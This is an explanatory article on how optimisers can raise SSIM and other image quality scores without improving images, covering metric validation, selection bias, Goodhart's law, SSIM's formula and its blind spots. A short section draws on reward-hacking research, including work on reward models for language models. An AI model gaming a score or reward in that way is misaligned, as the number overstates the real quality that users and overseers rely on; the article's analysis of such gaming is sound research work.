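# Can SSIM and other perceptual metrics be gamed by optimisers, and what does that mean for scoring model outputs?

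## Image quality metrics and what it means to game one

An image quality metric is a formula or program that gives an image a score meant to predict how good people would find it. Because asking people is slow and expensive, engineers use these scores to compare compression methods, choose settings for video encoders and train neural networks. The best-known metric is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of an image with those of its original in small windows, and gives a perfect copy a score of 1. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that streaming and social media companies use SSIM and its multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, to control the encoding of many billions of pictures and videos a year.

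Every image quality metric has errors. If people use the metric only to measure images, the errors affect only the scores. But when a program searches for images that score higher, the errors also influence which images it produces, and the score can rise while image quality stays the same or gets worse.

### Kinds of metric

A full-reference metric, such as SSIM, scores an image by comparing it with a known original, called the reference. This suits compression, where the original is always available. A no-reference metric uses only the output, or the output and the prompt that produced it, so it can score a photograph with no clean original or a picture that a model generated. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) also lists reduced-reference methods, which have only partial information about the original.

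Set-level scores give one number to a whole collection of images. The Fréchet inception distance, for example, compares the statistics of thousands of generated images with those of thousands of real ones. A score that is nearly useless for a single image can still be useful for a set. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, examined networks that estimate the probability that an image is computer-generated. On single images, the estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.366 with human ratings. They suggest that its average over many outputs may still indicate how photorealistic a method's results are, though they did not test this.

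The simplest full-reference metric is the mean squared error, or MSE. For a reference x and a test image y with N pixels each:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels, turned round so that higher is better. With L as the largest possible pixel value (255 for an ordinary 8-bit image):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

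Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 32 grey levels to a photograph gives an MSE of 32², or 1,024, and a PSNR of about 18 decibels. Making every pixel 32 levels brighter gives the same MSE and PSNR, provided no pixel hits the upper limit. The noisy version looks grainy, while the brightened one looks clean but a bit pale. Both formulas treat each pixel separately and ignore how vision works, which is why, as Venkataramanan and colleagues note, PSNR matches people's opinions rather poorly.

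### How researchers validate a metric

The usual test compares a metric's scores with human ratings of a fixed collection of images. *A statistical evaluation of recent full reference image quality assessment algorithms* (Sheikh, Sabir and Bovik, 2006) tested ten metrics on 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, a collection now known as LIVE. The distortions were JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, white noise, blur, and transmission errors in JPEG2000 files. According to Wang and Simoncelli, 20 to 25 people rated each image on a continuous quality scale, and the researchers standardised each person's ratings before averaging them.

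Researchers then rank the images by the metric and by average rating, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The result depends heavily on the collection of images. MS-SSIM reaches about 0.95 on LIVE, but Ding and colleagues report 0.79 on TID2013, which has 3,000 images and many more kinds of distortion, and only 0.25 on a collection of images produced by denoising algorithms.

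Part of the trouble is that no collection of test images can come close to covering the space of possible images. Wang and Simoncelli point out that this space has as many dimensions as an image has pixels, so even one sample from each orthant (each combination of high and low across all the pixels) would take 2ᴺ images, where N is the number of pixels. For a small picture of 512 by 512 pixels, N is 262,144. Sparse coverage would be tolerable if the images that matter resembled the ones in the collection, but optimisation breaks this assumption. The noise and blur in LIVE came from procedures that had nothing to do with any metric's formula, whereas an optimiser moves towards whatever images the formula scores highly, including those with types of damage that nobody thought to put in the test.

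Ding and colleagues tested whether metrics that predict human ratings well also make good training goals. They trained 44 networks, one for each combination of eleven full-reference metrics and four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing images. Twenty-five people then compared the results in pairs, with the original alongside, and picked the better image. MS-SSIM predicts the ratings in standard collections far better than mean absolute error (the average size of the pixel differences), but as a training goal it gave no statistically significant gain over mean absolute error on any of the four tasks. The test used 20 images, so it could have missed a small gain, but it did not show the large advantage that the validation scores would suggest. Several other well-validated metrics did worse than mean absolute error.

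Later work has found the same gap with newer metrics. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, report that metrics which excel at predicting ratings do not necessarily work well as training goals. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HoOPOE*, studied holographic displays, where laser light leaves a grainy speckle over the image. They optimised one hologram for CVVDP, a detailed model of human contrast vision, and another for a loss function of their own. The CVVDP hologram scored more than one unit higher on CVVDP, where a one-unit difference means that roughly three in four viewers should prefer the higher-scoring image. Yet the other image looks better, although this judgement rests on the researchers' own inspection, since their user study compared different loss functions. Optimisation runs from different starting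 points ended at similarly good CVVDP scores, so the researchers concluded that the search had reached images that CVVDP systematically scores too high, rather than getting stuck.

Rank correlation remains the primary way to evaluate metrics, as *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (2025) confirms. It measures how well a metric orders images roughly like those in the collection, but it does not show that the metric is safe to optimise.

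### What counts as gaming

Gaming a metric means raising its score by optimisation without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it. Optimisation is any process that searches for outputs or settings with a higher score, including gradient descent, network training, tuning a few parameters by hand, or making a hundred versions and keeping the best. Quality means what people report when they rate or compare images under stated conditions, since viewing distance, zoom and the presence of the original can all change their answers. A rise in quality matches the rise in score when it is as large as the same gain in score would predict among images that nobody had optimised. Gaming therefore includes cases where quality rises too little, stays flat or falls, in increasing order of seriousness.

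This definition is looser than those of "reward hacking", the related term for systems that learn by maximising a numerical reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires that the measured reward correlate with the true one under some ordinary baseline behaviour, and that optimising it then push the true reward below the baseline. A network whose SSIM rises sharply while its pictures improve only slightly doesn't meet that definition, but the case still matters for scoring because the number overstates the improvement. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) treats a measured reward as entirely safe if raising it can never lower the true one, and shows that only trivial cases qualify when every possible randomised behaviour is allowed. One can therefore expect almost any metric to be gameable in principle, though how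 much gaming takes place in practice has to be established empirically.

Gaming exploits ordinary measurement error, which exists even without an optimiser. A metric with a correlation of 0.95 scores some images too high and others too low, and these errors tend to cancel out over a large unselected collection. An optimiser keeps the overestimates and discards the underestimates.

A system that overfits to a test set learns the peculiarities of the images in it, so its score drops on new ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats overfitting as another case of a measure failing when it is optimised, which is reasonable mathematically. But overfitting and exploiting SSIM need different remedies, because new images expose overfitting, while a network that has learned to exploit SSIM will keep doing so on images it has never processed.

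Adversarial examples are usually inputs with a change too small to see that makes a program's output badly wrong. Singh, Rajput and Vishwakarma (2026), in *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?*, created adversarial examples for no-reference metrics. They shifted each pixel of a raw underwater photograph by at most 2 levels out of 255, using ten steps of a gradient method. In every scene, and on all five metrics they attacked, the altered photograph outscored the enhancement that people had rated best. This is gaming, since the score rose while the picture hardly changed. Gaming can also happen without an attacker and with visible changes. Ding and colleagues' networks produced obviously damaged images that still scored highly on the metric.

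Legitimate tuning and gaming may involve the same search over the same settings. The search counts as tuning if viewers see an improvement about as large as the score indicates. Ding and colleagues cite early image restoration and video coding projects that replaced MSE with SSIM and got better-looking results. Distinguishing tuning from gaming requires evidence about perceived quality, which neither the code nor the engineer's motives can provide.

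### Three cases

Some video encoders have a setting that spends their limited bits wherever they raise SSIM most. The setting is good engineering if viewers see an improvement in line with the score, but using it is gaming SSIM if they see none, even if the manual describes it openly. Scores can also vary with the software used to calculate them. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared public implementations of SSIM and found differences in window shape, scaling and treatment of borders that can change the results significantly. They call this a "bendable ruler". Someone who tries several implementations and reports the highest score is also gaming SSIM, because the images have not changed.

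A sharpening filter that viewers like cannot be gaming SSIM, because sharpening moves the image away from the reference and lowers the score while perceived quality rises. Ding and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing full-reference metric rewards proper enhancement. VIF, an information-based metric, is a partial exception because it was designed so that an image can score above its reference. When Ding's team trained networks on VIF, the networks exaggerated local contrast, which made the images significantly worse in most of the experiments.

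With no-reference metrics, the same filter can be used to enhance an image or to game the score. Singh and colleagues applied extra saturation, sharpening and local contrast enhancement to underwater photographs and scored the results with UCIQE, a standard formula in that field based on colour and contrast. In one collection of 200 scenes, the edited photograph outscored the enhancement with the best human ratings 95 per cent of the time. In a viewing study with 20 people and 12 kinds of edit, UCIQE still scored the edit higher in 91 per cent of the pairs where most people had preferred the raw photograph. Light sharpening that pleases viewers is enhancement, but it becomes gaming when someone increases it further because UCIQE keeps rising. A photographer who oversharpens out of bad taste, without ever looking at a score, isn't gaming UCIQE, even if the image scores higher than it should.

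In the remaining case, which is the most common in research papers, a team trains a model on SSIM and then reports its SSIM. This does not prove gaming, but it makes the reported score almost useless as evidence of quality. Ding and colleagues trained 44 networks, and 43 of them came first on the metric they had been trained on when tested on images outside the training set. The researchers used this to check that training had worked, and such a result can show little else. Evidence of quality has to come from people, or at least from a held-out metric, meaning one that was not used to train, tune or select the system.

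A second metric is a useful check only if it does not share the weaknesses of the optimised one. *BFORE* (2026) presents a method for brightening dark photographs that optimises a naturalness score called GNS. The researchers also report GNS and, unusually, ask outright whether they have gamed it. They answer that GNS agrees well with NIQE, an older no-reference metric, across 90 results. This check is better than none, but both metrics estimate how natural an image's statistics look, so an optimiser could fool both. The correlation is also pooled over different photographs, so it may partly reflect which photographs were easy. PSNR fell as GNS rose. The researchers attribute this to overexposed references in the dataset, which may be right, but they did not test it with viewers.

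### Picking the best of a hundred

Selecting images by score inflates the score, even without clever search or peculiar images. Suppose a program makes 100 versions of an image and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the version's true quality and the metric's error, which are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

The score is then normal with variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.414. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal is about 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is 1.414 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Since quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, each accounts for half of any high score on average. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and the other half of its expected score comes from error.

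Selection did help, because a version picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. Picking by true quality would have given 2.51. But the winning score is, on average, twice the true improvement, and searching further does not change that ratio. The best of 10,000 has an expected score of about 5.4 and an expected quality of about 2.7. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states the general principle that an unbiased estimate becomes biased once one selects for its highest values. It also notes that this should be the easiest form of the problem to beat. Anyone who knows the two distributions can halve the winning score to get the expected quality. A scoring team rarely knows them, and ratings on LIVE don't provide them for a new optimiser's images.

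The wider pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed in 1975 that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control. In his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart traces this "jocular footnote" to the early 1970s, when formulas for the demand for money broke down in many countries, almost always for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

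How badly a measure fails depends a good deal on its rare, extreme errors. Normal errors have light tails, so very large ones are extremely rare. If the errors in the example instead follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink much more slowly, the winner of 100 typically scores about 46. But its expected quality is below 0.1, barely better than a random pick, because almost any version with a huge score has it because of a huge error. Stopping at the best of ten would give a better image.

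El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the general theory for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates falls extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors have heavy enough tails, the correlation can turn negative, so that pushing the score higher does harm. Their rough rule for such cases is that a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the goal can already be counterproductive if one keeps less than the top 14 per cent, and that keeping the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. No image metric comes close to that on any human-rated collection. The rule applies only to metrics whose errors have heavy enough tails, and not all do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the errors of several reward models (learned scores used as training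 signals, here for language models) and found them consistent with light tails.

The effect of optimising a metric also depends on whether its error is independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs an example in which dependence between the two makes the goal fall faster when the error has a lighter tail. Some dependence seems likely for images. When Ding and colleagues trained networks on metrics that rely mainly on local gradients, the networks produced ringing, a pattern of false ripples along edges. The ripples helped the score by keeping the gradient statistics close to those of the original, but they also made the pictures look bad.

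## How SSIM is computed and which errors it forgives

It can be hard to tell whether a metric's errors depend on image quality, especially if the metric is built on a neural network. SSIM is easier to examine because its formula is only a few lines long, and a calculator is enough to work out how much a given kind of damage lowers the score.

SSIM grew out of the universal quality index, which Zhou Wang and Alan Bovik described in *A Universal Image Quality Index* (2002). The index treats any distortion as a mixture of three things: a loss of correlation with the original, a change in brightness and a change in contrast. Wang and Bovik wrote that it used no explicit model of human vision, yet agreed surprisingly well with people's ratings.

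Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, kept the three factors and added small constants that stop the formula from dividing by almost zero. They justified the formula by assuming that human vision is highly adapted to extracting the structure of a scene, so a loss of structure should predict a loss of quality. Earlier perceptual metrics were instead designed to estimate how visible each error was.

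To illustrate this, they altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210. Brightening it gave an SSIM of 0.990 and stretching its contrast gave 0.917. Adding black and white specks gave 0.775, blurring gave 0.705 and JPEG compression gave 0.695. Stretched contrast is easy to notice, but a simple adjustment of the pixel values would undo nearly all of it, while blur and compression permanently remove detail.

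### The formula

In the standard version of SSIM, each window covers 11 by 11 pixels of a greyscale image, and a Gaussian (bell-shaped) weighting with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels favours the middle, so that the central 5 by 5 pixels carry about 83 per cent of the weight. Take a window x from the reference and the matching window y from the test image. The calculation needs their means μx and μy, their standard deviations σx and σy (a measure of contrast), and their covariance σxy, which is large when both windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The luminance, contrast and structure terms are:

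l = (2·μx·μy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

c = (2·σx·σy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

s = (σxy + C₃) / (σx·σy + C₃)

The constants are C₁ = (0.01·L)², C₂ = (0.03·L)² and C₃ = C₂/2, where L is the largest possible pixel value. For 8-bit images L is 255, which gives C₁ = 6.50, C₂ = 58.52 and C₃ = 29.26. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and report that changing them hardly affected the results.

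The general definition raises each term to its own exponent before multiplying. Most people set all the exponents to 1, and the choice of C₃ then lets the contrast and structure terms merge:

SSIM = [(2·μx·μy + C₁) · (2·σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁) · (σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The window moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the image's score is the unweighted average of the scores at all positions. A window can score below zero if light and dark have swapped places.

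A little algebra shows more directly what lowers the score:

1 − l = (μx − μy)² / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

1 − c·s = (variance of the error x − y) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

Each loss is a squared error divided by a measure of how bright the two windows are, or of how much their pixel values vary. The same error therefore lowers SSIM less in a bright window than in a dark one, and less in a busy window than in a flat one.

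This is enough to separate the brightened and noisy photographs that had the same PSNR. In a window with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 20, brightening by 32 levels gives an SSIM of 0.976 and the noise gives about 0.46.

### The perceptual case for each term

Wang and colleagues link the luminance term to Weber's law, which holds that the smallest brightness change people can notice is roughly a fixed fraction of the background brightness. If the test window is brighter than the reference by a fraction R, and C₁ is small enough to ignore, l depends only on R. Brightening a window by 10 per cent gives an l of 0.995 whether it started at a grey level of 100 or 200.

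The contrast term has been linked to contrast masking, the tendency of a busy pattern to hide another pattern laid over it. A given change in contrast lowers the score less where the contrast was already high. The structure term is essentially the correlation between the two windows after removing differences in brightness and contrast. The argument for this term is that lighting changes the brightness of a surface but not the shapes of the objects.

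In *Understanding SSIM* (2020), Jim Nilsson and Tomas Akenine-Möller dispute all three links. They found no scientific support for the idea that a correlation coefficient matches what people perceive as structure. They also point out that Weber's law and contrast masking describe a stimulus against its background within a single image, whereas SSIM compares the brightness and contrast of one image with those of another.

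This objection is strong for the luminance term, because someone looking at an evenly brightened picture has no original background to judge it against. It is weaker for noise on a texture, because both are in the same picture and the texture can hide the noise. It is harder to tell whether SSIM reduces its penalty for errors in busy areas by the right amount.

### Brightness errors

In a flat grey image the standard deviations and the covariance are zero, so c and s both equal 1 and SSIM reduces to the luminance term. These are the scores for some pairs of flat greys:

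| Reference | Test | Difference | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 (white) | 253 | 2 | 0.99997 |
| 255 (white) | 200 | 55 | 0.971 |
| 128 | 126 | 2 | 0.9999 |
| 0 (black) | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 0 (black) | 26 | 26 | 0.01 |

The score for the second row is (2·255·200 + 6.50) / (255² + 200² + 6.50), or 0.971. For the fourth it is 6.50 / (4 + 6.50), or 0.62. A difference of two levels is hard to see at either end of the scale, but it barely lowers the score near white and lowers it by 0.38 near black. Turning white into a clearly visible light grey lowers the score by only 0.03. Against a black reference, the score has already fallen to about 0.01 by grey level 26, so it can fall by only another 0.01 over the remaining 90 per cent of the grey scale.

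Nilsson and Akenine-Möller attribute SSIM's exaggeration of dark differences to the squared means in the denominator. The usual sRGB encoding probably makes this worse. It already gives dark tones more levels than an encoding proportional to light would, roughly in line with what people can distinguish, so dividing by brightness exaggerates dark differences a second time.

The same pattern appears in photographs. In one of their image pairs, the moon's surface has changed substantially in brightness, but the map of local SSIM values shows this as a smaller error than a line of dark text that most people would struggle to see. In a heavily blurred picture, the sun has lost much of its brightness, but the largest penalties fall on dark regions that have barely changed. An optimiser that must leave a brightness error somewhere will therefore score best by leaving it in the highlights.

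### Noise in flat areas, textures and edges

Now add noise of variance V to a window, and assume the noise is unrelated to the pattern already there. The mean hardly changes, so l stays near 1. The variance of the test window becomes σx² + V and the covariance stays at σx², which gives:

c·s = (2·σx² + C₂) / (2·σx² + V + C₂)

Adding noise of variance 100 (a standard deviation of 10 grey levels) to a perfectly flat patch gives a score of 58.52/158.52, or 0.37. Adding it to a textured patch of variance 2,500 gives 5,058.52/5,158.52, or 0.98. In the flat patch, the whole loss comes from the contrast term, because the reference has no contrast. In the textured patch, the contrast term is 0.9998, and nearly all of the small loss comes from the structure term. A very small amount of noise lowers the score about 86 times as much in the flat patch as the same amount does in the textured one.

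An optimiser can exploit this by moving error from flat regions to textured ones without reducing the total. An image that is half flat and half textured, with noise of variance 100 everywhere, has an average SSIM of 0.675, ignoring windows on the boundary. If the optimiser removes the noise from the flat half and doubles the noise variance in the textured half, the MSE is still 100, but SSIM rises to 0.981. Viewers would probably prefer the second image too, since the texture hides some of the noise.

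But SSIM discounts noise in textured areas extremely heavily. With the flat half clean, the noise in the textured half could grow to a variance of about 9,400 before the average SSIM fell back to 0.675. That noise would have a standard deviation of 97 grey levels, compared with 50 for the texture itself, and the MSE of the whole image would be 47 times its starting value. Few people would call that picture as good as the one with faint noise all over.

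A strong edge raises the score of nearby noise just as texture does, because the formula uses only the variance in the window, which can be as high at a boundary between two smooth surfaces as on a textured one. Suppose an edge separates grey 50 from grey 200, and noise of variance 100 is added to both sides. When the window's centre is three pixels from the nearest pixel across the edge, the Gaussian weighting gives the far side about 4.5 per cent of the weight. This raises the reference variance from zero to about 960 and the noise's score from 0.37 to 0.95. At four pixels, the score is still 0.82.

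Some discount for errors near edges is reasonable, since a detail can also mask errors next to it. But Nilsson and Akenine-Möller show that SSIM scores are high over a wide area around edges. In a computer-generated scene with noise of similar strength on both sides of an object's outline, SSIM was close to 1 in a broad band along the outline. In a photograph with an error spread evenly across it, all three SSIM terms were close to 1 on the edges, so none of them reflected the error there.

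SSIM can also miss gradual changes in shading. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a grey ramp, running from dark to light, with its mirror image. The structure term was 0.86 when the ramp was 256 pixels wide, −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16 pixels.

The value is high because the constant C₃, 29.26, is much larger than the variance. A slope of one grey level per pixel has a variance of only about 2.24 within the window, so s is (−2.24 + 29.26)/(2.24 + 29.26), or 0.86, even though every slope runs the wrong way. The luminance term penalises part of this error, but it also has weaknesses. In one test scene, disturbing blotches on a green floor hardly showed up in the SSIM map.

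### False alarms in fine patterns

SSIM also penalises some differences that people can barely see, so a program optimising for it will try to remove them, and may leave or worsen more visible ones as a result.

The clearest case is a checkerboard of one-pixel squares compared with the same checkerboard with black and white swapped. From a normal viewing distance, both may look the same even grey. Their means and contrasts are identical, but their pixels are perfectly negatively correlated, so SSIM is −0.996, the lowest value the structure term can reach.

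A much fainter pattern can make SSIM negative. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller made a reference image from a portrait of Einstein by adding 6 grey levels to every other pixel in a checkerboard pattern and subtracting 6 from the rest. The test image had the opposite pattern. They judged the difference between the two images nearly or completely invisible, but many pixels had negative SSIM values. In a flat area the formula gives (−72 + 58.52)/(72 + 58.52), or −0.10.

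They also compare a black and white checkerboard with a flat grey of 128. The pair scores 0.0036, although they say the two images can be indistinguishable to a viewer. This example is less convincing than the inverted pair because its images differ in average brightness. On a standard display, the checkerboard emits half as much light as white, while grey 128 emits only about a fifth, so the checkerboard should look clearly lighter from a distance.

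The researchers made these judgements of visibility themselves on one calibrated monitor, without a wider viewing study, although the scores follow directly from the formula. The false alarm also depends on the image size at which SSIM is computed. In their 2004 tests, Wang and colleagues first halved the resolution by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels. That step turns both checkerboards into the same flat grey, so the pair would score 1.

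### Averaging and multiple scales

Because SSIM is a plain average over windows, a severe error in a small area barely lowers the score. If 1 per cent of the windows score 0 and the rest score 1, the image scores 0.99. In a 1,920 by 1,080 video frame, 1 per cent of the windows is an area about 143 pixels square, which is large enough to hold a face. Faint noise with a standard deviation of about 7 grey levels, spread over an image with the texture variance of 2,500 used above, also gives a score of 0.99. Wang and colleagues mention that some regions could be weighted more heavily, but they used equal weights, and that became the standard.

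MS-SSIM changes how much each size of detail counts. It calculates the contrast and structure terms on the full image, then halves the resolution and calculates them again, until it has five scales. It compares luminance only at the coarsest scale. With j running from the finest scale (1) to the coarsest (5), the score is:

MS-SSIM = l₅^0.1333 · Π (cⱼ·sⱼ)^wⱼ

The weights wⱼ, from the finest scale to the coarsest, are 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333. Because the finest scale has the smallest weight, fine noise lowers MS-SSIM much less than it lowers ordinary SSIM. If each halving of resolution averages blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, it cuts the variance of random noise to a quarter. Noise of variance 100 on flat grey then scores 0.37, 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99 at the five scales, and the weighted product is 0.83. The same image scores 0.37 on ordinary SSIM.

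MS-SSIM also penalises brightness errors less than SSIM does, because it raises the luminance term to the power of 0.1333. Changing a flat white image to grey 200 scores 0.971 on SSIM and 0.996 on MS-SSIM. The penalty is so weak that brightness and colour can drift when a network trains on MS-SSIM, and dull colours are one known result.

The fractional exponents cause a further problem, which Nilsson and Akenine-Möller believe they were the first to identify. The structure term can be negative, and a negative number raised to a fractional power is not a real number, so many programming languages return "not a number" instead of a score. Common implementations of MS-SSIM average each scale over the whole image before applying the exponents, so this happens only if a scale's average is negative. Ordinary photographs rarely cause this, but an optimiser starting from random pixels could. Replacing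 negative values with zero avoids the error, but then every reversed pattern gets the same score, however strongly it is reversed.

### Colour

SSIM's formula applies to greyscale images, and the usual way to score a colour image is to convert it first:

grey = 0.299·red + 0.587·green + 0.114·blue

Many different colours become the same grey when an image is converted to greyscale. A pure red of value 255 and a pure green of value 130 both become grey 76, so swapping one for the other leaves SSIM at 1. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller reduced the red, green or blue part of a colour until the score fell to about 0.99, and in all three cases the change was easy to see. In a photograph of a house, the door and window shutters had clearly changed colour but still scored highly because their grey values were the same. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller advise against using SSIM on colour images at all.

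Wang and colleagues found that adding colour information made little difference to their results on compressed photographs, but warned that this might not hold in general. Some software calculates SSIM separately for brightness and two colour channels, then combines the three scores with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

When Venkataramanan and colleagues looked for better weights, they got the best results by giving each colour channel a weight of −0.3, relative to 1 for brightness. A negative weight may improve the correlation with ratings on a fixed set of images, but it would make the metric a very bad optimisation target, because an optimiser could score higher than a perfect copy by damaging the colours. If scores are rescaled so that a perfect copy gets 1, an image with perfect brightness and both colour channels damaged to 0.5 would score (1 − 0.15 − 0.15)/0.4, or 1.75.

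### Is SSIM more than a normalised MSE?

Some researchers doubt that SSIM adds much to MSE. In *A comprehensive assessment of the structural similarity index*, Dosselmann and Yang (2009) took 15 well-known test images and made five sets of ten distorted versions of each, using noise, blur, compression, sharpening and coarser grey levels. They ranked the images in each set by SSIM and by MSE. Over the 75 sets, the rank correlation between the two metrics averaged 0.91 and ranged from 0.64 to 1.

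This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the distortions varied enormously in severity. In the set presented in detail, MSE runs from 3.5 to 14,653, and any reasonable metric would rank the mildest distortions ahead of the worst. When the distortions were closer in severity, the metrics disagreed. MSE ranked a noisy image (692) below a strongly blurred one (567), while SSIM ranked the noisy image (0.51) above the blurred one (0.12).

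Dosselmann and Yang also derived formulas that convert SSIM into MSE and back. The conversion also needs the brightness and contrast of every window, so an image's MSE can't be calculated from its SSIM alone. They left out the constants, arguing that these only keep the arithmetic stable. But SSIM without constants, in the 8 by 8 windows they used, is the universal quality index of 2002. Without C₂, a perfectly flat patch scores zero when even the faintest noise is added to it.

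On 344 compressed photographs, Wang and colleagues measured a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.963 for SSIM, 0.901 for PSNR and 0.863 for the older index. The older index also used a different window, so the constants may not explain the whole gap between it and SSIM, but Wang's team believes the main reason was the older index's instability in nearly flat regions.

Alain Horé and Djemel Ziou found a similar link between SSIM and PSNR in 2010. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller report that, for images of similar brightness with SSIM values between 0.2 and 0.8, the relation is close to a straight line. The reason is visible in the formulas. If two windows have the same mean and one ignores the constants, then with S for the SSIM value:

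PSNR = 10·log₁₀(L² / 2σxy) + 10·log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

The second part rises almost linearly from −6 decibels at S = 0.2 to +6 decibels at S = 0.8. The first part depends on the covariance, which for a mildly damaged window is close to the variance of the original. SSIM and PSNR therefore agree closely about different amounts of damage to the same content. But if one window has ten times the covariance of another and the same SSIM, its PSNR is 10 decibels lower. Martini reaches a compatible conclusion for JPEG-style compression, that SSIM is in many cases a content-aware version of PSNR and can be estimated from PSNR and the image's variance.

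Algebraically, it is therefore fair to call SSIM a locally normalised MSE. Most of the rating evidence indicates that the normalisation makes it a moderately better predictor of quality. Dosselmann and Yang quote correlations on the LIVE collection of 0.939 for SSIM and 0.871 for PSNR, and consider the gap surprisingly small. The squared correlations imply, however, that SSIM leaves only about half as much of the variation in ratings unexplained, roughly 12 per cent compared with 24 per cent for PSNR.

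Other comparisons are less favourable to SSIM. Dosselmann and Yang cite Amy Reibman and David Poole, who found that MSE beat SSIM on video damaged by lost data packets. They also cite a master's thesis on the same kind of damage, which did not establish a difference between the two metrics. HDR-VDP's *Comparison of quality metrics for the LIVE database* lists a rank correlation of 0.949 for MS-SSIM and 0.929 for DCT-PSNR, a variant of PSNR.

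The choice of SSIM software can matter more than the choice between SSIM and PSNR. Venkataramanan and colleagues ran 13 implementations of SSIM with their default settings and found rank correlations with human ratings of 0.79 to 0.95 on LIVE and 0.61 to 0.76 on the more varied TID2013 collection. The best implementations generally shrink the images to roughly 256 pixels on the shorter side before comparing them. This improves agreement with ratings but discards fine detail, so errors in that detail have little or no effect on the score.

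Wang and colleagues also tested SSIM with an optimiser. They added noise to a small photograph until its MSE reached 2,500, which gave an SSIM of 0.302. They then used a gradient method to change the pixels while holding the MSE fixed, which raised SSIM to 0.934 in one run and lowered it to −0.541 in another. The high-scoring image preserved the local structure of the original very well, while the low-scoring one had changed dramatically, with its contrast reversed in places. SSIM's normalisation clearly helped here, since both images had the same MSE. But the search started from noise and kept the total error fixed, so the test doesn't show how SSIM behaves when an optimiser can choose the size of the error as well as its location.

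## Why SSIM is neither a distance nor convex, and what follows

When an optimiser can change both the size and the location of the error, its path depends on how the score varies from one image to the next. MSE is convenient here because its square root is a distance and MSE itself is convex, so a downhill search can't get trapped in a false minimum. Brunet notes in *A Study of the Structural Similarity Image Quality Measure* that MSE remains the most common optimisation criterion in image processing, partly because of such mathematical properties. SSIM is neither a distance nor convex. The lack of these properties causes problems, but it doesn't explain why bad images sometimes get high scores.

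### Distances and drift

Mathematicians use the word "metric" more strictly than engineers do. They mean a distance, which is a function d that obeys three rules for all images x, y and z:

- d(x, y) is never negative, and is 0 only when x and y are identical.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

The last rule, the triangle inequality, is that a detour through y can't be shorter than the direct route. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller point out in *Understanding SSIM* that SSIM's inventors never claimed it was a distance in this sense.

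SSIM gives identical images a score of 1, so the natural candidate for a distance is the loss, 1 − SSIM. The loss obeys the first two rules, but flat images with grey levels of 100, 110 and 120 are enough to break the third:

| Images compared | 1 − SSIM | Square root of 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 110 | 0.0045 | 0.0673 |
| 110 and 120 | 0.0038 | 0.0614 |
| 100 and 120 | 0.0164 | 0.1280 |

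The first loss, for example, is 10² / (100² + 110² + 6.50). The losses for the two small steps add up to 0.0083, about half the loss for the direct comparison. This is because the loss uses a squared error, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. MSE breaks the triangle inequality for the same reason, with 100 for each step and 400 for the direct comparison.

Suppose a program edits an image repeatedly and accepts each edit if the new version has an SSIM of at least 0.995 against the previous one. Starting from flat grey 100, it can brighten the image by 10 levels ten times. Every step passes, since the lowest score is 0.9955, and the ten losses (1 − SSIM) add up to only 0.025. But the final image, at grey 200, has an SSIM of 0.80 against the original. Smaller steps make the change even harder to detect. With 100 steps of one level each, every step scores above 0.9999 and the losses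 add up to 0.0025.

If the program also optimises a no-reference score that happens to favour bright images, it will keep brightening the image as long as each step passes the check, even if nobody designed it to cheat. The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original.

### Turning SSIM into a distance

If the original is no longer available, a true distance can at least put an upper bound on how far the image has drifted from it. In *A Class of Image Metrics Based on the Structural Similarity Quality Index*, Brunet, Vrscay and Wang split SSIM into the luminance term, S₁, and the product of the contrast and structure terms, S₂, and show that √(1 − S₁) and √(1 − S₂) are both distances.

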